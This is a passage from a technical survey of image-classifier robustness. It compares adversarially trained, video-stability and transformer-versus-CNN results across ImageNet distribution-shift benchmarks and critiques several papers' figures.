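Here x is an image, y its label, w the network's weights and L the loss. The inner part searches for the altered image x̂ with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The size of the alteration can be at most ε, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 4/255 lets every value change by up to 4 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attack change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

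Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate the solution with PGD, the attack used in the 2020 testbed. A hundred steps per image would make training far too slow. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used three steps, each two-thirds of the perturbation budget. Each weight update still takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training.

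An attack can change a prediction through fine pixel patterns that people barely notice, so a network that resists attacks has to rely on something else. Earlier studies had found that such networks depend more on shape and that their features match human perception better. Liu and colleagues checked this by removing the fine detail from each image and restoring it gradually until the network classified the image correctly, and adversarially trained networks needed less detail. Shape should survive a change of camera or setting better than fine texture does, so it was reasonable to expect adversarial training to bring some gain on new photographs.

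Adversarial training lowers ID accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.1 percent on ImageNet, but one adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reaches only 62.4 percent. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, cites a theoretical analysis that calls the trade-off inherent and later work that claims to reconcile robustness with accuracy. In its own comparison, the newest robust models lose less accuracy than the early ones, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

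### New photographs

These are the results of Taori and colleagues for the plain ResNet-50 and six adversarially trained networks:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under four attacks (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 21 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, budget 4/255 | 62.4 | about 60 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-50, budget 8/255 | 47.9 | 47 | +1.35 |
| ResNet-50, a cheaper "free" version of the method | 60.5 | 57 | −0.03 |
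| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 38 | +0.58 |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 65.3 | 39 | +0.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 68.3 | 41 | −0.11 |

Feature denoising adds blocks inside the network that smooth its internal maps, because attacks tend to leave noise there.

Adversarial training works against the attacks it was designed for. The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255 loses only 2 or 3 points under attack, while the plain network loses 55. On ImageNetV2, however, the effective robustness ρ of the adversarially trained networks is close to zero. The ρ of +0.53 is smaller than that of ordinary ResNet-50s with similarly low ImageNet accuracy. The ρ of +1.35 relies on an extrapolated trend line, because that network's ID accuracy of 47.9 percent is below that of AlexNet, the least accurate standard model in the published results.

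Even if both values are real, they don't help in practice, because relative robustness τ is strongly negative. With a budget of 4/255, the drop in ID accuracy lowers the ResNet-50's ImageNetV2 accuracy by about 14 points, and the rise in ρ from −0.77 to +0.53 recovers 1.3 of them, for a net loss of about 13 points. With a budget of 8/255, the drop in ID accuracy takes away about 27 points and the rise in ρ recovers 2.1. Someone who wants accurate labels for new photographs is better off with the plain network, unless they also expect attacks.

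Across all the non-standard models in the testbed, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness under natural shift was −0.05 on ImageNetV2, −0.26 on ObjectNet, and 0.30 and 0.36 on the two sets of single video frames. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an effective robustness (ρ) of 6.4 on one of these sets, YTBB-Robust, but in most cases their raw accuracy was no better than the plain network's. They also gave steadier answers across neighbouring frames, which is a separate test. Adversarial training did not help with the testbed's image corruptions, on which the network trained with a budget of 4/255 averaged 32.4 percent accuracy and the plain one 41.6 percent. Taori and colleagues saw a particular drop on corruptions that affect the broad structure of the image, such as low contrast.

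AdvProp avoids the loss of accuracy. It trains on both ordinary and adversarial images but normalises them separately inside the network, so that the adversarial images do not distort what it learns from the ordinary ones. The testbed includes EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment alone and with AutoAugment plus AdvProp, which allows a fairly clean comparison. For EfficientNet-B3 to B7, adding AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.8 points and ρ on ImageNetV2 in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on average. For the smaller B1 and B2, ρ fell by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Accuracy under corruptions rose by 5 to 6 points for the five larger networks. So AdvProp is worth using, but most of its small gain on ImageNetV2 comes from higher ID accuracy.

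### Paintings, cartoons and toys

On ImageNet-R, the set of renditions that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, an adversarially trained network with feature denoising had, by contrast, the highest ρ of any model trained without extra data in Taori and colleagues' testbed. Its ρ was 22.7 points, about twice the best result for DeepAugment, and its τ was +5.7, so the gain outweighed the loss of ID accuracy. The highest raw accuracy without extra data, 57.8 percent, came from an AdvProp model with a ρ of 7.5. That model is an EfficientNet, which starts from a higher ID accuracy than the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment, so its lead in raw accuracy does not show that AdvProp is the better method.

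Hendrycks and colleagues had tested adversarial training on the same images and found that it hurt accuracy. Their ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255 misclassified 68.6 percent of the renditions, compared with 63.9 percent for the plain network. Adversarial training also raised the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes from 7.9 to 25.1 percent. The gap between the error rates on renditions and photographs shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the network got much worse on photographs.

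The two findings are more similar than they look. Suppose the trend on ImageNet-R has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, which is a guess based on the slope for ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.1 to 74.9 percent would score about 13 percent on the renditions. The adversarially trained network scored 31.4, which would put its ρ near 19, not far from the denoising model's 22.7. On this rough estimate, both networks had large effective robustness, but only the denoising model had enough to make up for its lost accuracy.

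Later results suggest that adversarial training usually helps on ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, all with a budget of 4/255, which scored 38.3, 39.4 and 40.3 percent. Their plain ResNet-50 scored 35.4, close to the 36.1 that Hendrycks and colleagues had measured, so the two papers' results probably differ because of the adversarially trained networks and not the testing. Hendrycks and colleagues had taken their adversarially trained network from another paper, and it may have been a weak example.

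### Comparing networks of equal accuracy

Liu and colleagues evaluated 55 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained versions of several newer architectures. They concluded that for a given architecture there is a trade-off between resistance to attacks and robustness to natural shifts, and that the shape-based features of adversarially trained networks generalise poorly to real-world shifts. But they compared raw accuracies. Their tables also allow a comparison between networks whose ID accuracy is nearly equal (all figures are accuracies in percent):

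| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 72.2 | 59.7 | 13.4 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 72.4 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 78.2 | 66.9 | 20.0 | 40.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.1 | 66.2 | 17.7 | 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Ordinary | 84.3 | 74.2 | 27.1 | 53.5 |

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by about 7 points on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the network still does as well on both as VGG-19, a normally trained network with the same ID accuracy. Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L almost matches the normally trained ResNet-152 on ImageNetV2 and is 2.3 points behind it on ObjectNet. Most of the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to poorly generalising features is therefore expected of any network with the same ID accuracy.

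On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained networks lead by 19 to 20 points at equal ID accuracy, far more than the choice of baseline could explain. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training works better when it starts from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. If ConvNeXt-L started from such weights, the extra data may account for part of its lead.

The pattern fits Hendrycks and colleagues' explanation for DeepAugment, since a network that depends less on texture has an advantage when the texture changes. ObjectNet instead changes the background and viewpoint, and relying on shape may not help much with those changes.

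### Does resistance to attacks follow a line of its own?

An adversarially trained network is also meant to withstand attacks on the new images. Robust accuracy measures this as the share of images a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Miller and colleagues pointed out that robust accuracy is not linearly related to ordinary accuracy, because ordinary training gives a network little or no resistance to attack, however accurate it is.

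Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, asked whether a network's robust accuracy on images like those it was trained on predicts its robust accuracy on shifted ones. They tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. Most were trained on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet. For the ImageNet models, they attacked images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, as well as the ImageNet-C corruptions. That takes 80 rounds of attacks per model, so they used a fast attack whose results were, on average, within 0.2 points of the much slower standard attack's.

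Robust accuracy on ImageNet fell by an average of 27 points under these shifts. The best model, a Swin-L transformer, fell from 59.8 to 23.6 percent. For most shifts, a straight line relating robust accuracy on unshifted and shifted images explained more than 90 percent of the variation between models. The fit was clearly worse for ImageNet-A and for noise, fog and contrast. Models with high robust accuracy on unshifted images lost more of it under shift. The slope for fog was only about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on clear images corresponded to a gain of about one point in fog.

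Li and colleagues extended these lines to estimate a ceiling: a model with perfect robust accuracy on ImageNet would reach only 43 percent under the shifts. They concluded that existing methods are unlikely to give high robustness on shifted data. The low slopes support that conclusion for the near future, but 43 percent is not a reliable estimate of the ceiling. The best model has 60 percent robust accuracy, so the calculation extends the line by another 40 points. The result also depends on the scale, because Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages, whereas any rising line on a logit scale predicts 100 percent under shift for a model that scores 100 percent on familiar images.

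They also adapted effective robustness to robust accuracy, to see which techniques beat the new line. Training on extra data helped, as did newer architectures, with vision transformers gaining the most. Most kinds of data augmentation raised robust accuracy under shift but reduced effective robustness. Variation regularisation, a training method designed for unforeseen attacks, beat the line on shifted CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy there was 31.4 percent, compared with 30.2 for standard adversarial training on the same architecture, but its ordinary accuracy on the original images was much lower, at 72.9 percent instead of 83.4.

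Doing well on corrupted images does not make a method resistant to attacks. CARD-Deck, the leading method on a public ranking of robustness to corruptions, classified 96.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5 percent of shifted ones correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 1.0 and 0.5 percent, respectively.

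## Do robust models give stable answers across neighbouring video frames?

A classifier can label one frame of a video correctly and the next one wrongly, although the two look the same to a person. Such errors matter for any system that acts on every frame, such as a driverless car. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, and adversarially trained networks do lose less accuracy between neighbouring frames than ordinary networks of equal accuracy. But they are less accurate on single frames to begin with, so the ordinary version of the same network usually does at least as well across neighbouring frames.

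### Scoring a clip by its worst frame

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets from labelled videos. ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from ImageNet-Vid, and YTBB-Robust from YouTube-BoundingBoxes. From each video they took one random anchor frame and the ten frames on each side of it, about 0.3 seconds either way.

Neighbouring frames are not always alike, because a camera can swing or an animal can turn its head. Four trained reviewers therefore compared 71,660 pairs of frames. They rejected pairs with a wrong label, with marked movement or blur, or with a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, visible in only one frame. Together, they then reviewed every rejected or doubtful pair and kept only those that a majority found similar. They kept about 81 percent of all pairs. The finished sets have 1,109 and 2,030 anchor frames,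 although Taori and colleagues give 2,530 for YTBB-Robust. Each anchor frame has a median of 20 similar frames.

The score, called pm-k for "plus or minus k frames", uses the worst frame in each clip:

acc(pm-k) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max over b in Sₖ(aᵢ) of L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of clips, aᵢ is the anchor frame of clip i and yᵢ is its label. Sₖ(aᵢ) is the set of similar frames at most k frames away, and L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. One wrong prediction makes the maximum 1, so the clip counts as wrong. The pm-0 score is ordinary accuracy on the anchor frames.

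Suppose a clip shows a dog on a lawn, and a classifier labels the anchor frame and 19 of its 20 neighbours "dog" but the remaining neighbour "sheep". The classifier is right on 20 of 21 frames, or 95 percent. The clip counts as correct under pm-0 and wrong under pm-10, the same result as if the classifier had missed all 20 neighbours.

This test is strict because small error rates add up over 20 frames. A classifier with an independent 1 percent chance of misclassifying each neighbouring frame would fail on 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of the clips whose anchor frame it got right. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult clips, which makes the failure rate lower.

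### How much accuracy falls

The table shows accuracy on the anchor frames and then under pm-10, in percent, with the drop in brackets:

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 → 52.5 (15.0) | 57.0 → 43.8 (13.2) |
| ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression | 68.8 → 53.2 (15.6) | 62.3 → 45.7 (16.6) |
| ResNeXt-101 with adversarial training and feature denoising | 54.3 → 40.8 (13.5) | 53.6 → 43.2 (10.4) |
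| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 (15.1) | 91.4 → 82.0 (9.4) |
| ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 → 70.2 (14.6) | 92.9 → 84.7 (8.2) |

Shankar and colleagues report that accuracy fell under pm-10 by a median of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. The second figure looks too low, since nearly every model in their full results lost between 11 and 19 points on YTBB-Robust. Fine-tuning on video frames raised accuracy a great deal but left the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust almost unchanged. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 5 points on the anchor frames but only 2 under pm-10.

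Visible differences between frames explain little of this. The fine-tuned ResNet-152's drop was only 1.8 points larger on unreviewed clips than on reviewed ones for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 1.1 points larger for YTBB-Robust. Video compression may play some part, since the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points when the team left out one type of compressed frame. But they considered such differences modest, and the drop may also have shrunk because a classifier has fewer chances to fail on a clip with fewer frames.

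Object detectors, which also have to locate the object, had similar trouble. Three lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of mean average precision, the usual detection score. They lost nearly as much when the team scored only the location.

### The exception for adversarial training

Taori and colleagues used pm-0 as ID accuracy and pm-10 as OOD accuracy. On these two tests, effective robustness ρ therefore measures how stable a model is within a clip and excludes the effect of moving from ImageNet photographs to video.

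Most robustness interventions stayed on the trend, but adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to attacks correlated with ρ at 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust, but at about zero on ImageNetV2. The adversarially trained networks account for most of the correlation on the two video datasets.

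Relative robustness τ is less encouraging. Among the ResNet-50 variants, adversarial training brought an average ρ of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust, but an average τ of −8.5 and −0.7 respectively. The plain ResNet-50 gets more clips right from start to finish on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On YTBB-Robust, the adversarially trained variants are about equal to it on average, and a few do better. The sets may differ because the adversarially trained network in the table above is 13 points behind the plain ResNet-50 on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but only 3 points behind on those of YTBB-Robust.

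The plain ResNet-50 is also a hard baseline to beat. ResNet-34 scores 68.0 percent on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, almost the same as ResNet-50, but its score under pm-10 is 48.0 percent, 4.5 points lower than ResNet-50's.

EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (ρ). Google trained it by self-training, in which one network labels a large set of images and another learns from those labels with noise added during training. On YTBB-Robust, it scores 63.5 percent under pm-10, where the trend predicts about 56, for a ρ of 7.4. Its ρ of 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is weaker evidence because it is within the scatter of ordinary networks.

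### Why adversarial training might steady a network

The pm-k score is defined like accuracy under attack, but with a set of similar frames in place of the set of small alterations. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change to any single pixel value averaged 213 on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas attacks usually stay within 16. Even a slight camera movement can cause this by putting a dark edge where there was bright sky. Among the pairs where a classifier got the first frame right and the second wrong, fewer than 0.01 percent were within the attackers' limit. Adversarial training must therefore help in some less direct way.

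The path that a video takes through a network's internal features may be related to how stable the network's answers are. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply this path bends in networks from 2022 and earlier. If xₜ is the feature vector for frame t and vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the change from the previous frame, the bend at frame t is the angle between vₜ and vₜ₊₁. Earlier experiments had suggested that human perception straightens natural videos. Most of the adversarially trained networks also made the path straighter than it was in the raw pixels, while ordinary networks made it more curved. Networks built for robustness to corruptions, and anti-aliased networks, did not straighten it in the same way.

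On videos unlike its training images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame than an ordinary one. This compares only two networks, and a network that always gave the correct label a low probability would look steady too.

### The dispute over colour

Gu and colleagues found that a simple colour test predicted steadiness on video almost perfectly. They trained 12 architectures on frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. For each of the 24 networks they measured

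R(f) = P( f(d(x)) = y | f(x) = y )

Robustness here is the probability that a network labels a changed image correctly, given that it labelled the original correctly. The change could be a step to a nearby video frame or a synthetic distortion. Robustness to nearby frames correlated with robustness to changes in colour saturation (0.96), hue (0.95) and brightness (0.93). The researchers concluded that colour distortions are a good substitute when no video is available.

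Taori and colleagues replied that standard accuracy drives both measures. Conditioning on a correct first frame removes only part of its influence, because a more accurate network is also more likely to get the next frame right. In their testbed, effective robustness to saturation changes had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.38 with ρ under pm-10. They also tested for a causal link with a network trained on images with altered saturation. It lost 1 point when saturation changed, compared with 12 for the baseline, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline.

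The saturation experiment covers a single network, but the figures from Gu and colleagues also support the reply. Their more accurate networks were more robust both to colour changes and on video. The networks also form two separate groups. Those trained from scratch reached accuracies of 72.5 to 80.4 percent, while those that started from ImageNet weights reached 83.9 to 88.7 percent. Any two measures that improve with pretraining would correlate strongly across these two groups.

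Taori and colleagues also pointed to a difference in the data. Gu and colleagues did not have people review their frames, whereas the reviewers of YTBB-Robust had to add missing labels to 41 percent of its anchor frames.

The two studies also reported very different losses, partly because they scored the clips differently. Suppose a network classifies ten anchor frames correctly, one per clip, but misclassifies 10 of their 200 neighbours. Its conditional score is 95 percent however the errors are spread. Its pm-10 score is 90 percent if all the errors are in one clip and zero if every clip contains an error.

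Gu and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, but it did not help consistently across the 12 architectures. This does not necessarily contradict the later results. All their retrained networks stayed within 1.2 points of their original accuracy, so the adversarial training was probably weaker than the kind that produced high ρ and low accuracy in the 2020 testbed.

### Newer models

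The 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, includes pm-0 and pm-10 scores for some larger models:

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | 88.0 → 82.1 | 67.7 → 63.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images | 85.8 → 72.2 | 68.9 → 57.7 |
| CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1 → 77.2 | 68.7 → 63.1 |
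| CLIP choosing among class names, without ImageNet training | 95.3 → 89.2 | 95.2 → 88.5 |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP lost about 0.9 on the logit scale both with and without ImageNet training, although it lost 11.9 points with that training and 6.1 without it. Ordinary networks in the 2019 results mostly lost between 0.6 and 0.9 on the logit scale, so the 6.1-point drop is roughly what higher accuracy would predict. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 0.5 on the same scale.

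Recent work finds the same problem in systems that process video frame by frame. *Albireo* (2026), which runs object detectors on small devices, describes "detector flicker", in which a detector finds an object in one frame and misses it in the next even though it is still visible. Without changing the detector, the system keeps an object for up to two missed frames if the detector was recently confident about it.

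*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured flicker in models that label every pixel of drone footage. One model, SegFormer, changed the label at 25.4 percent of pixel positions between consecutive sampled frames. Some of this comes from the drone's movement, but for another model, SegEarth-OV, correcting for that movement lowered the average flicker per scene only from 30.3 to 26.2 percent.

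*Instant Video Models* (2025) proposes add-on modules that stabilise image networks on video, and defines stability as the absence of change between adjacent predictions. A network that gave every frame the same wrong label would be perfectly stable by this definition but would score zero under pm-10, so gains in stability alone do not imply gains on the 2019 benchmarks.

Video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words, usually see only a few evenly spaced frames. *Before It Fades* (2026) moved these frames slightly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and its accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 73.4 and 73.5 percent. But many answers can change even when accuracy is steady. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, kept the interval between frames fixed and moved only the starting point. They asked each multiple-choice question with its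 options in ten different orders and took the most common answer. With eight frames per clip, moving the starting point changed this answer on 15 to 20 percent of questions in four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy moved by less than two points because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Repeating a run with identical frames changed at most 3.7 percent of answers.

Not all of this is due to the frames. When the frames stayed the same, the most common answer from five of the orders still differed from that of the other five on about 19 percent of questions, so the models were often undecided. Changing the starting point raised this rate by 6 to 9 percentage points. The test is also looser than pm-10, because in a one-minute clip with eight frames, moving the starting point by a third of the interval between frames shifts every frame by 2.5 seconds, which can change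 what the frames show.

Using more frames helped only partly. On the Video-MME benchmark, going from 4 to 32 frames reduced Qwen2.5-VL's disagreement between starting points from 34.7 to 22.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues had more success running the model on three interleaved sets of eight frames and averaging its probabilities for each answer. With this method, moving the starting point changed 10.1 percent of answers in Qwen3-VL, a newer model, compared with 18.2 percent for a single set of eight frames and 13.3 percent for all 24 frames at once. Averaging was about as accurate as a single run on 32 frames, but took three times as much computation as a single run on eight.

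## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Every network in the 2020 testbed was convolutional. Vision transformers caught up with the best convolutional networks on ImageNet at about the same time, and several papers in 2021 reported that they were also much more robust. Most of that lead disappears on natural shifts when the two kinds of network have equal ID accuracy, although transformers tend to stay ahead on synthetic corruptions. Researchers have credited the lead to transformers' attention mechanism, their training methods, and the large datasets used to pretrain them.

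### How the two kinds of network differ

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so a value in an early layer depends only on nearby pixels, and information from distant parts of the picture combines only after many layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches instead. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each patch becomes a list of 768 numbers. The network adds information about where each patch sits and passes all the patches through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, every patch can draw on every other patch through self-attention:

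Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes a query, a key and a value for each patch, and these form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a patch's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A transformer has to learn this, so it usually needs more data or heavier augmentation.

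### What a fair comparison has to match

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters (the numbers a network learns) with a ViT-B with 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, training length and augmentation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised another study for comparing transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, with convolutional networks trained only on the standard version.

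Matching the number of parameters is not enough to make a comparison fair. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 each have a little over 300 million parameters and differ only in patch size, 16 or 32 pixels. But Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/16 does four times as much computation per image, and it is also several points more accurate on ImageNet.

If two networks have the same ID accuracy, the difference in their OOD accuracy equals the difference in their effective robustness ρ, whatever the slope of the trend. Matching networks on ID accuracy therefore makes it possible to compare their ρ without fitting a trend, and none of the 2021 comparisons fitted one.

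### Equal size or equal accuracy

The best check comes from *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021). It compares vision transformers and ResNets of several sizes, some of them up to four times as wide as usual. Some networks were trained only on ImageNet, while others were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or Google's much larger JFT collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The natural shifts were ImageNet-R, which contains renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

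They concluded that transformers trail ResNets after training on little data and overtake them after training on enough. This is true for networks of similar size. Among those pretrained on JFT, ViT-L/16 beats a somewhat larger ResNet-101x3 by 2.6 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ImageNet-A. But it also has 0.8 points more ID accuracy, and small gains in ID accuracy go with large gains on ImageNet-A. The study did not control for ID accuracy, but its full results include pairs in which it is nearly equal (accuracies in percent):

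| Pretraining data | Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet only | ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 78.0 | 23.0 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 84.0 | 38.0 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 84.1 | 34.0 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 307 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 84.8 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
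| JFT | ViT-L/16 | 307 | 87.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |
| JFT | ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 51.2 |

The transformer leads in four of these eight comparisons and the ResNet in the other four. The transformer's lead is clearest in the first ImageNet-21k pair, and the ResNet's is clearest after pretraining on JFT, where it leads by 3 points on ImageNet-R and 7 on ImageNet-A, even though ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet had misclassified. On the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, the transformer leads in all four pairs, by 2 to 6 points.

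Transformers still have a practical advantage. ViT-L/16 reaches about the same accuracy as ResNet-152x4 with a third of the parameters, so a user limited to a given model size may well get higher OOD accuracy from the transformer. That gain comes from higher in-distribution accuracy, as the trend predicts.

### A ratio of 4.3

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) made a much stronger claim. It compared ViT with BiT, the same family of enlarged ResNets, on six datasets, two of which, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, contain natural shifts. In its best-known result, ViT-L/16 scored 28.1 percent on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the score of a comparable BiT network, ResNet-101x3.

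Their appendix does not support this ratio. It lists ResNet-101x3 at 10.4 percent, which would make the ratio 2.7. A ratio of 4.3 roughly fits ResNet-101x1, a network with 45 million parameters that scored 6.4 percent. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 25.0 percent for a ResNet-101x3 with the same pretraining, and with that score the ratio is 1.1.

The two papers' ImageNet-A scores for four vision transformers differ by at most 0.03 points, so the discrepancy is in the ResNet scores. Differences in how the two teams prepared the images could explain it. Paul and Chen took their ID accuracies from earlier papers, which reported 84.7 percent for BiT and 85.2 percent for ViT. But in their own test on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images, BiT scored only 79 percent and ViT 83 percent. Their set-up may therefore have put the ResNets at a disadvantage. The comparison also does not control for ID accuracy.

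Paul and Chen also measured the effect of pretraining alone on one transformer, ViT-B/16. After training on ImageNet, it scored 8.6 percent on ImageNet-A and 28.2 percent on ImageNet-R. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, those scores rose to 21.7 and 41.8 percent. ResNets also gain a great deal from larger datasets, so pretraining can explain a transformer's lead only when the convolutional network was not pretrained.

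### The training recipe

Bai and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They compared DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters, with a ResNet-50. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the models reached almost the same ID accuracy, 76.8 and 76.9 percent. They still trained DeiT-S with its own optimiser and strong augmentation (RandAugment, mixup and CutMix), because it overfits without them.

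The transformer's lead against adversarial attacks came from its activation function and data augmentation. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3 percent of images correctly under a 100-step attack and ResNet-50 classified 32.3 percent. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, with the smoother one that transformers use raised its score to 40.3 percent. Another attack pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 47.7 percent under this attack and ResNet-50 scored 19.7 percent, but ResNet-50 rose to 52.4 percent when trained with the augmentations CutMix and RandAugment.

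DeiT-S kept its lead on shifted images, by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues reported that changing the training set-up had only subtle effects on these results, and attributed the leads to the transformer's attention-based architecture. Because the models' ID accuracy is so closely matched, the leads are real differences in ρ. But ImageNet-A is the only natural shift among the three, and it is a poor test for this pair because its photographs were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Any ResNet-50 does badly on them, while a different architecture with the same ID accuracy makes somewhat different mistakes and is likely to score higher.

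Pinto and colleagues object to the matching because cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation makes it much less accurate than it could be. The result is therefore of little use to someone choosing the best available model. They instead compared published networks trained with their standard recipes, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The transformers were ViT and Swin, and the convolutional networks were BiT and ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers. From tests on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings), they concluded that ConvNeXt could be as robust and reliable as the transformers, and sometimes more so, with no clear winner overall. They did not hold ID accuracy equal, so their result is better evidence about which model to use than about which has the higher ρ.

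*CNS-Bench*, from 2025, shows how much the recipe matters within one architecture. Its test images come from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, so they are not a natural shift. Small add-ons to the generator control 14 shifts, such as painting style, tattoo style, snow and fog, at five strengths each. The benchmark has about 192,000 images of 100 ImageNet classes and covers more than 40 classifiers. For each shift, a model f has the score

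score(f) = Σₛ [E(f, s) − E(f, 0)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s) − E(AlexNet, 0)]

where E(f, s) is its error rate at strength s, and strength 0 means no shift. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means that the model loses as much accuracy as AlexNet. These are averages over all shifts for models of broadly similar size:

| Network | Type | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet, older recipe | 0.926 |
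| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet | 0.686 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | DINO, which learns without labels, then ImageNet | 0.636 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet, modern recipe | 0.610 |
| VMamba | State-space model | ImageNet | 0.574 |

The transformers DeiT3-B/16 and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture, but they are near opposite ends of the table, with both convolutional networks between them. Changing the training recipe moved the score by 0.32, while the best transformer and the best convolutional network differ by only 0.08. VMamba, which processes patches as a sequence but has no self-attention, ranked first, and its ImageNet accuracy was similar to the others'.

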